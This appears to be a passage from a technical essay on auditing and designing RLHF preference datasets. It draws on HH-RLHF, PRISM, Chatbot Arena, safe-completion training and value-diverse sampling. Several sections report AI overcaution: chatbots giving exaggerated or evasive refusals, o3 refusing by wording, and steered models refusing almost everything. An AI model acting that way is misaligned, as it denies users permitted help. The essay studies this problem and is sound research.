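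Scoring two responses separately can also lead to contradictions. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) sorts responses to safety prompts into justified refusals, unjustified refusals, helpful compliance and harmful compliance. An AI judge's labels produced a strict preference in 443 pairs, and in 295 of them helpful compliance beat a justified refusal. But a refusal is presumably justified only if the request is harmful, and compliance is helpful only if it isn't, so both labels are unlikely to be right for the same prompt. This combination never occurred in the same pairs when both responses were labeled using a shared description of the prompt. An auditor who used the judge's labels would probably have misunderstood what differed in two-thirds of the pairs. Auditors can avoid this by deciding once per prompt whether the request is harmful before scoring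 the responses.

### Differences that come bundled

Chehbouni and colleagues' audit also shows why the fifth step matters. They judged only 11.8% of the chosen responses acceptable, meaning that the chatbot had refused for safety reasons or had explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless because the chatbot had failed, by producing nonsense, repeating the question or asking for more information. So roughly four out of five harmless responses in their sample were failures.

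When a harmless but less competent response beats a harmful one, a simple count of pairs that differ in harmlessness would include the pair and miss the difference in competence. A reward model trained mostly on pairs like this could learn to reward either harmlessness or incompetence, since both would fit the choices. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that language models trained on the dataset might learn to optimise for failures. An auditor could detect the problem by scoring each response for both harmlessness and competence, then checking whether the differences in the two scores are correlated across pairs.

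### Finding dimensions that nobody named

The audit so far covers only dimensions that somebody thought of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find dimensions automatically. It distinguishes measurable preferences, the features on which paired responses differ, from expressed preferences, the features that predict the annotators' choices.

Movva and colleagues first convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct each difference from a list of features, most of which are zero for any one pair. They use 32 features for each dataset, about four of which are nonzero in a typical pair. A feature is positive if response A has more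 of some property, negative if response B has more of it, and zero if neither has it.

The features are just numbers at this stage, so the next step is to describe them in words. GPT-5 reads five pairs for which a feature has a large value and proposes a description, such as "uses emojis". GPT-5-mini then uses the description to label 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these labels correlate significantly with its values. The remaining features are the measurable preferences, and finding them doesn't require the annotators' choices.

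The expressed preferences come from separate logistic regressions, each of which predicts the choices from one feature and controls for the difference in length. Each effect is a change in win rate, which is how much more often a response wins when it has more of the feature than its rival and the two are equally long.

They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. Chatbot Arena's data comes from a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' responses. PRISM and Community Alignment consist of conversations about values, the Reddit dataset compares comments by their upvotes, and Tulu 3 is a mixture of data for training language models.

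| Dataset | Features described | Features that predict choices | Example of a feature | Pairs that differ on it | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 22 | 7 | refuses the request | 16% | −31 |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | stresses sustainability | 13% | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | engages with violent or illegal requests | 9% | −14 |
| PRISM | 23 | 13 | won't give opinions on controversial topics | 20% | −14 |
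| Reddit | 25 | 12 | uses informal language or slang | 10% | +7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16 | 7 | fulfils a harmful request | 27% | −34 |
| Tulu 3 | 19 | 15 | gives a short, minimal response | 42% | −34 |

The 27% for PKU-SafeRLHF is well above the 16.3% of pairs that were mixed in the yes-or-no count. The two figures come from different versions of the dataset, but one likely reason for the gap is that two unsafe responses can still differ in how fully they comply with a harmful request.

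A few features capture much of what is predictable about the choices. Movva and colleagues measure this by the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Averaged over five of the datasets, it was 0.672 for the features and 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same choices. The features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on average, but this ranged from 93% on Chatbot Arena to 30% on HH-RLHF. On HH-RLHF, even a classifier with access to the full embeddings achieved only about half of the reward model's improvement, so much of the signal was out of reach before the sparse autoencoder came in. The method is therefore least complete on the dataset that developers have used most for harmlessness. (A short list of features also needn't mean that people have few values.)

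The active features resemble the reasons people give for their preferences. Some Community Alignment annotators explained in writing why they preferred a response. Of 5,000 explanations, 60.4% matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

### Two datasets with the same instructions

PRISM and Community Alignment gave their annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values with a chatbot, but their response pairs differ in different ways. In PRISM, responses to questions about abortion or religion differ mainly in tone and in whether the chatbot engages with the question. Community Alignment has no feature about refusing to answer, and its responses differ in content. In 20% of its pairs, for example, only one response recommends traditional, cautious choices that respect authority, and doing so raises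 that response's win rate by 17 points. PRISM has no such feature. Movva and colleagues attribute the contrast to how each project produced its responses. PRISM drew them separately from 21 language models, while Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values.

A developer who wanted to know how much people value tradition could learn something from Community Alignment and very little from PRISM, though both projects set out to study values.

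But Community Alignment's expressed preferences need careful interpretation. Annotators strongly disfavoured responses that stressed sustainability, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. One user had asked what to wear to a formal event and another how to build a website. The annotators may have been rejecting the irrelevance, and a reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant. Controlling for length doesn't solve this problem, so an auditor would also have to score relevance or find pairs in which sustainability is relevant.

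### Relabelling the harmful choices in Chatbot Arena

In Chatbot Arena, the paired responses differ on safety, but visitors favour the less safe one. Refusing a request has the largest effect of any feature on their choices. In the pairs where this feature is strongest, one response typically refuses a toxic request and the other complies, and visitors almost always chose the one that complied.

Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest. They trained a small reward model on the result and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where random guessing scores 25%. Accuracy on its safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, while accuracy on the other questions changed by no more than the margin of error. Arena also uses its votes to rank chatbots, and the same swap changed the ratings of 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points.

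The two Arena releases they used contain about 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so relabelling a small minority of pairs was enough to change the reward model's behaviour on safety. But an accuracy of 46.2% is still poor, and the swapped labels record the researchers' preferences rather than those of Arena's visitors. The swap also required pairs in which one response refused and the other complied.

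### Connectivity in four public datasets

Connectivity is an overall check on how well the training pairs cover the differences among test pairs, and it doesn't require naming any dimension. Pukdee and colleagues computed it for four public datasets. Using fixed embeddings from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they fitted a linear reward model to 10,000 pairs from each dataset. They then tested all four reward models on the same comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, with labels from an existing reward model. The margin in the table below measures the gap between the fitted reward model's scores for the two responses in a pair.

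| Training dataset | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit comments) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Neither connectivity nor margin alone determines how the datasets rank by accuracy. SHP has the highest connectivity and PKU-SafeRLHF the lowest, but UltraFeedback has the highest accuracy, and HH-RLHF is slightly less accurate than PKU-SafeRLHF despite having almost four times its connectivity. SHP also has the smallest margin but the second-highest accuracy.

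Pukdee and colleagues argue that accuracy requires both connectivity and large margins. In their explanation, SHP beats the two safety datasets because its pairs cover more of the differences found in general instructions, and UltraFeedback beats SHP because its larger margins leave more room for error. The ranking agrees with their theory, but four datasets are too few to test an explanation with two factors. Connectivity also depends on the direction in the embedding that the pairs cover least, and people's actual reward may hardly depend on that direction.

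The absolute values are hard to interpret. Connectivity is 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback's connectivity to its own test set is only about 0.0009. The value may be this low because the embedding has thousands of directions and a limited sample makes the worst one look much worse than it is, or because the test pairs differ systematically from the training pairs. Either way, the values are more useful for comparing datasets than for judging a single one.

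Connectivity also depends on the test set. HH-RLHF has low connectivity to a set of general instructions, but it may still be a good source of information about harm. A developer who cares about harm should compute connectivity to test pairs that differ in harmfulness.

### When an audit finds nothing

If an audit doesn't list a dimension, that is only weak evidence that the responses don't differ on it, because the scoring method may be unable to detect the difference. Two answers to a medical question can have nearly identical embeddings even if one recommends ten times the correct dose. An AI judge that doesn't know the correct dose will rate them as equally accurate. The sparse autoencoder may not assign any of its 32 features to a rare difference, and some features never get a description that passes the check. For PKU-SafeRLHF, only 16 of the 32 did.

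The auditor can check the judge by planting some pairs that differ by a known amount. They could take 50 medical answers, change the dose in a copy of each, and have the judge score both versions. If the judge gives both versions the same score in 48 of the 50 pairs, its scores are not evidence that the dataset contains few differences in accuracy.

A dimension that varies but doesn't predict the choices is a different finding from one that never varies. Across the seven datasets, Movva and colleagues found 160 features with reliable descriptions, and 62 of them had no statistically significant effect. In 12% of PRISM's pairs, for example, only one response presented both sides of an argument, and the estimated effect on the win rate was zero. PRISM's annotators could have favoured balanced responses but, on average, didn't. A developer who confuses the two findings might pay for new pairs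 to measure an indifference that the data already showed, or conclude that people don't care about something they never had a chance to choose.

An average effect of zero can also hide opposite preferences. In Community Alignment, annotators disagreed most about whether a response should be prose or a list. They preferred lists on average, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred prose. With an even split, the average effect would have been close to zero even if everyone had a strong preference. An auditor can find the split by estimating the effect separately for each annotator, but only if the dataset records who made each choice.

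## Choosing prompts on which the responses can differ

The prompt limits how far two responses can differ. If someone asks for the capital of France, the responses may differ in length or friendliness, and a weak language model may name the wrong city, but any response a chatbot is likely to give will be harmless. But if someone asks how to poison a neighbour, one response could refuse and another could name a poison.

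The table below roughly shows what different prompts can bring out. A borderline request sounds dangerous or could serve a bad purpose, but has a safe, useful answer.

| Type of prompt | Example | Responses can differ in | Responses hardly differ in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | What is the capital of France? | accuracy, length, tone | harmlessness, moral outlook |
| Advice | Should I quit my job to look after my father? | warmth, caution, duty against self-interest | severe harm |
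| Contested question | Is abortion wrong? | stance, balance, religious or secular tone, willingness to give an opinion | dangerous detail |
| Dangerous request | How can I poison my neighbour? | harmlessness, refusal, explanation of the refusal | religious or secular tone |
| Borderline request | How do car thieves get into locked cars? | refusal, usefulness, dangerous detail | political stance |

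Even a suitable prompt can produce responses that don't differ, for example if the language model refuses every dangerous request in the same words. A developer can check for this by running the audit described earlier on a small sample of each type of prompt.

### Two tasks in HH-RLHF

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF through two separate tasks. In the helpfulness task, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help with things like answering questions or editing documents, and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke harmful responses, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful of the two. According to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), workers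 on this task picked topics within their own risk tolerance. The mix of harms in the data therefore depends on what they thought of and were willing to write about.

The first batch had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later batches added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons and only 2,000 harmlessness ones, which is why harmlessness makes up so little of the total.

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on sets of 42,000 comparisons, varying the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did significantly worse than chance on the other. If the helpfulness comparisons had contained no information about harmlessness, we would expect accuracy of around 50%. A model trained on them must have learned something that is wrong for dangerous requests, probably to favour responses that engage with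 the request. That is usually good for ordinary requests and bad for dangerous ones.

For the larger reward models, average accuracy on the two kinds of data rose steeply as the mixture moved away from containing only one kind, then levelled off. So a modest share of the second kind of prompt gave most of the benefit.

### The missing good answers

The harmlessness data contained few good answers to harmful requests. Annotators chose the more harmful response in each pair, which needn't lose any information about that pair, since the other response must be the less harmful one. But the chosen response also became part of the conversation, so each choice pushed the conversation in a more harmful direction before the next pair was generated. Bai and colleagues write that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might look like.

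The question workers answered also limited what the comparisons could show. A curt refusal and a thoughtful explanation of why the request is harmful are about equally harmless, so a worker who judges only harm has no reason to favour the explanation. Bai and colleagues use the term "hostage negotiator" for a chatbot that explains the harm and perhaps tries to talk the user out of causing it. Their comparisons could show that people consider a refusal less harmful than a plan for a robbery, but not whether people would prefer the negotiator's response to the refusal. Bai and colleagues also dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, which probably removed many pairs of similarly good responses.

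This is range restriction at the upper end of the scale. The audit by Chehbouni and colleagues fits this account, since they judged few of the less harmful responses acceptable.

Many of the early chatbots trained with these reward models gave exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Their responses to harmful requests scored near the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still well within the range. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and they advise others to let workers choose the better response instead. In early versions that did this, some workers were confused by having to provoke harm and then pick the least harmful response, and they made mistakes. A developer could avoid the confusion by having one person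 write the requests and another judge the responses. *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's follow-up later in 2022, lists eliminating evasive responses among its aims.

### Separating harmlessness from refusal

Suppose every pair of responses to a dangerous request contains one that refuses and one that complies. The refusal is then always the more harmless response, so the comparisons identify only the sum of the weights on harmlessness and refusal. If the refusal wins 95% of the time, that sum is about 3. The weights could be 5 for harmlessness and −2 for refusal, if people value safety and dislike being refused. They could also be 0 and 3, if people like refusals for their own sake.

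These two reward models rank an answer and a refusal differently when someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program. Both responses are harmless, so only the weight on refusal determines the ranking. The model with a weight of −2 scores the answer higher, and the model with a weight of 3 scores the refusal higher.

We can use borderline requests to separate the two weights. For example, a chatbot asked how car thieves get into locked cars could refuse, give a broad overview of known methods, or give step-by-step instructions. If we count the refusal and the overview as harmless, each pair of responses gives different information about the weights.

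| Pair | Difference in harmlessness | Difference in refusal | What the choices identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal against instructions | 1 | 1 | sum of the two weights |
| Refusal against overview | 0 | 1 | weight on refusal |
| Overview against instructions | 1 | 0 | weight on harmlessness |

If the overview beats the refusal 88% of the time, the weight on refusal is about −2, so the weight on harmlessness must be about 5. Any two of the three kinds of pair are enough to work out both weights. The weight on refusal includes the penalty for not getting an answer. The overview is also less detailed than the instructions, so a developer who wants to separate the effect of detail needs ordinary requests on which more detail does no harm.

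There is some evidence that reward models trained on safety data respond to refusals. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the models' internal activity into 16,384 features, looked for features whose activity differed greatly between chosen and rejected responses, and had GPT-4o rate how relevant these were to safety. They report that the safety features more active in chosen responses typically correspond to safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. The reward models may therefore have learned to favour refusal in general, or only when the request is harmful. To find out which, one would have to check whether the same features also raise the scores of refusals to harmless requests.

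### Grading safety and helpfulness separately

OpenAI has moved away from treating refusal as the safe response. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 model the same question about igniting a small pyrotechnic charge in two wordings. o3 answered fully when the question read like an engineering problem and refused when it sounded slightly more suspicious. OpenAI had trained o3 to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues instead train models to produce safe completions, which are as helpful as the safety policy allows.

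During reinforcement learning, one reward model grades how well a response follows the safety policy and another grades its helpfulness, each from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two grades. A response counts as helpful if it does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal well and offers safe alternatives.

Suppose a curt refusal gets 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, a safe overview gets 1 and 0.6, and dangerous instructions get 0 and 1. Multiplying the grades gives rewards of 0.1, 0.6 and 0. A severe violation gets no reward however helpful it is, and fully safe responses differ in reward only by their helpfulness. The "hostage negotiator" response would therefore get a higher reward than a curt refusal, a preference that a reward model could hardly learn from the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. But separate grades only help if the model that grades safety can distinguish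 safety from refusal.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, which they sorted by intent into benign, dual-use (possibly legitimate but open to misuse) and malicious. In a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a model that were meant to differ only in their safety training. According to an AI grader, the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. Its safe responses were also more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts and by less for the rest. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which received safe-completion training but also differed from o3 in many other ways. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones.

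Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than the other model's response | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The AI grader gives a plain refusal 1 point, safety education 2 and useful alternatives 3. This scale is close to what the new reward encourages, so part of the grader's result was almost guaranteed. The human results are more convincing because the reviewers applied their own standards. But the controlled experiment changed both the reward and the example responses used for training, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from grading the two dimensions separately. The company that developed the method also produced all of these results.

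### PRISM's three types of conversation

Prompts about danger elicit few opinions on subjects like religion or politics. To collect such opinions for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people to hold two conversations of each of three types. The participants wrote their own prompts.

| Type | What participants had to talk about | Conversations | Topics linked to this type |
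|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | anything | 3,113 (39%) | popular culture, recipes, travel |
| Values guided | something important to them or that represents their values | 2,460 (31%) | relationships, job search, religion and spirituality |
| Controversy guided | something that people around them would disagree about | 2,438 (30%) | gender and LGBTQ+ identity, the Israel–Palestine conflict, abortion |

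Kirk and colleagues grouped the opening prompts into 22 topics, leaving out about 30% that fitted none of them. They estimated how the type of conversation affected the chance of each topic, controlling for participants' demographics. Climate change was the only topic with no significant link to conversation type, so the instructions influenced what people talked about.

Guidance this broad still produces few prompts on particular issues. Religion and spirituality account for 5.5% of the opening prompts, and abortion for about 2%, or 158 conversations. Participants wrote their prompts in November and December 2023, during the war in Gaza, and would probably have raised other controversies in another year.

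Kirk and colleagues caution that a conversation's type doesn't always match how subjective it is. A values-guided conversation about finding a job, for example, may need only practical advice. Movva and colleagues found that even PRISM's contested questions mostly drew responses that differed little in content.

### Natural or targeted prompts

A designer can sample prompts from real users or choose prompts on which responses are likely to differ in a particular dimension. Natural prompts match the way people will use the chatbot, but they may contain very few dangerous requests. Suppose that one prompt in 500 is dangerous, and that half of the pairs for such prompts differ in harmlessness. Then 10,000 natural prompts with one pair each yield only ten informative pairs, which in the earlier example left even the sign of the weight uncertain. Adding 200 dangerous prompts increases the number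 of comparisons by 2%, but it raises the number of informative pairs to about 110 and reduces the standard error from 0.71 to 0.21.

Choosing prompts on which the responses can differ makes some types of prompt more common in the data than in actual use, and others less common. This doesn't in itself bias the reward model's weights, just as selecting employees by test score doesn't in itself change the slope of job performance on test score. The mix of prompts matters when people want different things in responses to different types of prompt and the reward model can't represent the difference. For example, if people like long answers to requests for advice and short answers to factual questions, a reward model with a single weight on length will learn a compromise that depends on how many prompts of each type are in the data.

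Reweighting can restore the natural mix. Each comparison's weight is its type's share of use divided by that type's share of the dataset. If dangerous requests are 30% of the dataset and 1% of use, each dangerous pair gets a weight of 1/30 and every other pair a weight of 0.99/0.70, or about 1.4. But then 3,000 dangerous pairs count as only 100 in training, which removes much of the benefit of collecting them. A neural reward model that sees each pair only once might learn little from them. It may be better to train on the targeted mix and apply these weights only when calculating averages.

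A large reward model may also fit both kinds of data well regardless of how they are weighted. Bai and colleagues had more helpfulness than harmlessness comparisons, so they tried giving the harmlessness data extra weight. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for their smallest reward model, which had 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for their largest, which had 52 billion. Weighting cannot supply missing evidence, though, because ten informative pairs are still only ten pairs even if each counts a hundred times.

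Researchers should also report results separately for each type of prompt, as Yuan and colleagues do for benign, dual-use and malicious requests. In PRISM, the language model Zephyr-7B ranked high in controversy-guided conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern, so an overall ranking depends on the mix of conversation types. Kirk and colleagues based their overall ranking on a subset with equal numbers of each type, which is an explicit mix but not necessarily a natural one. Filtering a dataset can also change the mix, so researchers should recount the types afterwards. When *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) narrowed PRISM to 7,463 conversations, mainly by removing those not entirely in English, the share of each type changed by less than half a percentage point, but a filter for toxic language could change the shares much more.

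Average accuracy can hide a serious failure even when it is weighted correctly. Suppose a reward model ranks 80% of ordinary pairs correctly but only 30% of dangerous ones. Its average accuracy is 65% if dangerous pairs make up 30% of the test, and 79.5% if they make up 1%. The second figure is the right average for everyday use, but it doesn't show that the reward model prefers the wrong response in 70% of dangerous pairs.

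## What independent sampling of responses leaves out

A prompt that invites different responses is of little use if the responses turn out alike. Developers usually get candidate responses by independent sampling, in which a language model answers the same prompt several times and no answer affects any other. Some developers take all the answers from one model, and others use many. PRISM used its 21 models only for a participant's opening prompt. Responses to later prompts all came from the model whose opening response the participant had preferred.

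With independent sampling, responses differ only by chance. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each token from a probability distribution. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, and at one, it samples from its unadjusted probabilities. If the model gives a religious answer with probability p, the probability that exactly one of two independent answers is religious is 2p(1 − p). That is 50% for p = 0.5 but only about 8% for p = 0.04. Adding a second model makes such mixed pairs more common only if its p is different. One model with p = 0.04 and another with p = 0.6 would produce a mixed pair 59% of the time, but with two models at p = 0.04, the rate would stay at about 8%.

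### A survey in five countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) examines whether independent samples cover the values people want in a chatbot's responses. Its example is a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a response that affirms their faith, and others a secular one.

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each country's population by age, gender, education and region. The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or for help talking to one's mother. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and picked a favourite from four short responses to each.

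Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, wrote all the responses. One response to each prompt was the model's default answer. For the others, Zhang and colleagues asked it for several perspectives on a named value dimension, then selected by hand one response from each end of the dimension and one balanced response. About 70% of the prompts used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found to account for most of the variation in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll.

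| Dimension | Lower end (scored 0) | Upper end (scored 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | religion, family ties, deference to authority, national pride | reason, individual autonomy, acceptance of social change |
| Survival to self-expression | economic and physical security, low trust and tolerance | environmental protection, equality for women and minorities, a say in decisions |

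A balanced response scored 0.5, and a participant's position on each dimension was the average score of the responses they chose. Most participants were near the middle, but in every country a substantial share fell in each of the four quadrants. The five countries looked similar, perhaps because the prompts were not political.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and sampled 20 responses to each at a temperature of one. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each response lay above or below the balanced response that people had seen. Its judgments were correct for 80% to 91% of the hand-labelled responses, depending on the language and dimension. In English, almost all the models' average scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. French, Italian and Portuguese responses leaned the same way but less strongly, and some models' Hindi responses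 shifted towards traditional and survival values.

In this comparison, the models' English responses matched only 41% of human preference scores. Zhang and colleagues got this figure by taking the lowest score any model had on each dimension and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% of people were more traditional or more survival-oriented than every model.

The 41% is probably too low. Zhang and colleagues left out every case in which a participant chose Llama's default answer, because it usually gave people two options at the same end of the scale. But participants chose it often, from 35% of the time in India to 61% in the United States. When Zhang and colleagues included these choices, preferences shifted towards self-expression, though many people in every country still leaned towards survival values.

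Leaving out the default answers also makes each person's score depend on very few choices. If the prompts were evenly split between the two dimensions, a participant saw about seven for each, and a typical American had about three choices per dimension left after the default answers were excluded. If people picked at random among the curated responses, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.24. The models' scores vary much less by chance because they average over every prompt on a dimension. Some of the contrast between people's varied scores and the models' uniform ones must come from this difference in measurement.

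### Sets of four that share an outlook

Someone building a preference dataset needs to know whether annotators get a choice at all. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a set of four sampled responses contained at least one of a given kind. Averaged over the models, only 15% of the sets included a traditional response and only 30% included a survival-oriented one.

If every prompt were equally likely to produce a traditional response, finding one in 15% of sets would mean that about 4% of individual responses are traditional. A developer would then have to sample about 23 responses per prompt to have a 60% chance of getting a traditional one. If the traditional responses come from only a few of the prompts, sampling even more would hardly help with the rest.

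Raising the temperature between zero and one did not reliably increase the variety of values in the responses. This isn't too surprising, since temperature acts on each token, while the values expressed depend on the whole response. When GPT-4o answered a user who was procrastinating and wanted to chat, all four samples began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind or what they were putting off.

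Studies have also found similarity beyond these two dimensions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of more than 70 models, examines responses to 100 open-ended requests and finds that individual models repeat themselves and that different models sometimes produce long identical passages. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), which covers 23 models and 13 languages, finds that models' responses resemble each other more than people's do in every language. The average similarity was 0.857 between responses from the same model and 0.750 between responses from different models, so using several models recovers some variety.

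*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that the 2025 paper used too easy a baseline, because it compared the similarity of responses to one prompt with the similarity of responses to unrelated prompts. Responses to the same prompt share a subject and vocabulary, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. Among same-prompt pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, the level of similarity that the 2025 paper had treated as convergence. The critique doesn't settle whether the effect is real, and the comparison with human responses answers part of the objection. But a developer still can't tell from a general similarity score whether two responses differ in a particular respect, such as religious outlook. Counting responses of each kind, as Zhang and colleagues did, is a better way to measure that.

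### Generating the responses together

The survey shows that Llama can write traditional responses when asked. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They instruct the model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes all four in one output, so the later responses can depend on the earlier ones.

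The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented response rose from 30% to 53%, even though the instruction doesn't mention religion, tradition or security.

Negative correlation can't explain all of this increase. If the instruction had only spread the traditional responses to each prompt more evenly across sets, without making them more common, the proportional gain would be largest when a quarter of the responses to a prompt are traditional. Four independent samples would then include a traditional response 68% of the time, and perfectly spread samples would always include one, which is 1.46 times as often. The overall share of sets with a traditional response could therefore have risen from 15% to at most 22%, and the share with a survival-oriented response from 30% to at most 44%. Both shares rose by more than this, so the instruction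 must also have made both kinds of response more common. If a model almost never expresses some view by default, a developer has to make that view more common in its responses as well as spread it more evenly across sets.

### Training on three versions of PRISM

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the choice of sampling method affects what a language model learns. They took the opening prompts from PRISM, used 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and made three datasets with four responses per prompt:

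- independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B
- PRISM's original responses, sampled independently from 21 models
- negatively correlated samples from Llama 3.3 70B

GPT-4o replaced the human annotators. For each of the four values, it compared every pair of responses in a set, and the one that did best overall became the chosen response. If the responses were equally traditional, the choice was arbitrary.

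They used the results to steer two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in four ways. Prompt steering put ten examples of chosen responses into the model's instructions. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the chosen responses. The other two methods trained the fine-tuned model further, with either DPO, which uses the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o then judged whether the steered model's responses expressed the target value more than the original model's did, so a win rate of 50% means no change.

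The table below gives the average win rates of the two Llama models after supervised fine-tuning and then after DPO.

| Target value | Independent, one model | Independent, 21 models | Negatively correlated, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% → 52% | 50% → 52% | 56% → 67% |
| Traditional | 50% → 49% | 55% → 55% | 70% → 81% |
| Self-expression | 54% → 63% | 53% → 62% | 74% → 91% |
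| Survival | 50% → 55% | 61% → 61% | 76% → 83% |

With independent sampling, most win rates stayed fairly close to 50%, even when the responses came from 21 models. Zhang and colleagues report that negatively correlated sampling raised them to around 70–90% for the fine-tuning methods. That range is roughly right for three of the values, but the range for secular-rational values was 55–70%, perhaps because the original models already leaned that way.

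Prompt steering gave less consistent results. With negatively correlated samples, it reached 77% and 86% on self-expression but had little effect on traditional or secular-rational values. On survival values, the smaller Llama model did worse with these samples (43%) than with PRISM's original responses (49%).

### New content or useful contrasts

These win rates measure how a trained language model behaves, and nobody trained a separate reward model in this experiment. A language model that imitates traditional responses will probably become more traditional, even if it never sees a secular response that an annotator rejected. Negatively correlated sampling provides more traditional responses to imitate, so the results of supervised fine-tuning are only weak evidence about within-pair differences.

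The most direct evidence is how much DPO adds to supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset, because DPO is the step that uses the rejected responses. Averaged over the four values and the two Llama models, DPO added about 12 percentage points with negatively correlated samples, compared with about 4 points with independent samples from one model and 3 points with independent samples from 21 models. We would expect this if the two responses in each independently sampled pair hardly differed on these values. The comparison is imperfect because DPO started from a different fine-tuned model in each case.

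Differences within pairs can't be the whole explanation, though. If responses differ enough for a model to learn a preference for self-expression, reversing the judge's preferences should provide about as much information about a preference for survival values. But with the responses from 21 models, DPO added 9 points for self-expression and nothing for survival. This may be because it is harder to train a language model to give responses it rarely gives. A reward model only has to score responses, so it might have learned both preferences from this dataset.

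The GRPO results test the preference data even less directly, because GRPO got its reward from GPT-4o, which compared the model's new responses with responses from the dataset. Zhang and colleagues also adjusted the penalty for moving away from the starting model, because some models had started refusing almost everything. In several runs, this penalty was four to eight times as strong for independent samples as for negatively correlated ones, which would by itself lower the win rates for independent samples. Negatively correlated sampling still did better where the penalties were equal. On traditional values, for example, its win rate was 83% for the smaller model and 79% for the larger one, compared with 51% and 62% for independent samples from one model.

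Using GPT-4o both to choose the responses and to score the trained models is less of a problem than it may seem, because the experiment tests whether training can transmit the judge's preferences, which it can do even if the judge sometimes misidentifies a value. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, GPT-4o scored 86% for traditional against secular-rational values and 78% for survival against self-expression, with half credit for some mistakes about ties. If a model trained on independent samples labelled by GPT-4o scores poorly when GPT-4o is also the judge, errors in the labels are not a good explanation.

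The high win rates are harder to interpret, because a model could satisfy the judge with superficial signals. One model trained on negatively correlated samples began its answer about organic food with "From a scientific perspective". A phrase like this might make an answer win on secular-rational values even if the rest had barely changed. When Zhang and colleagues later collected data from people, they told Llama to avoid such openings.

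### The Community Alignment dataset

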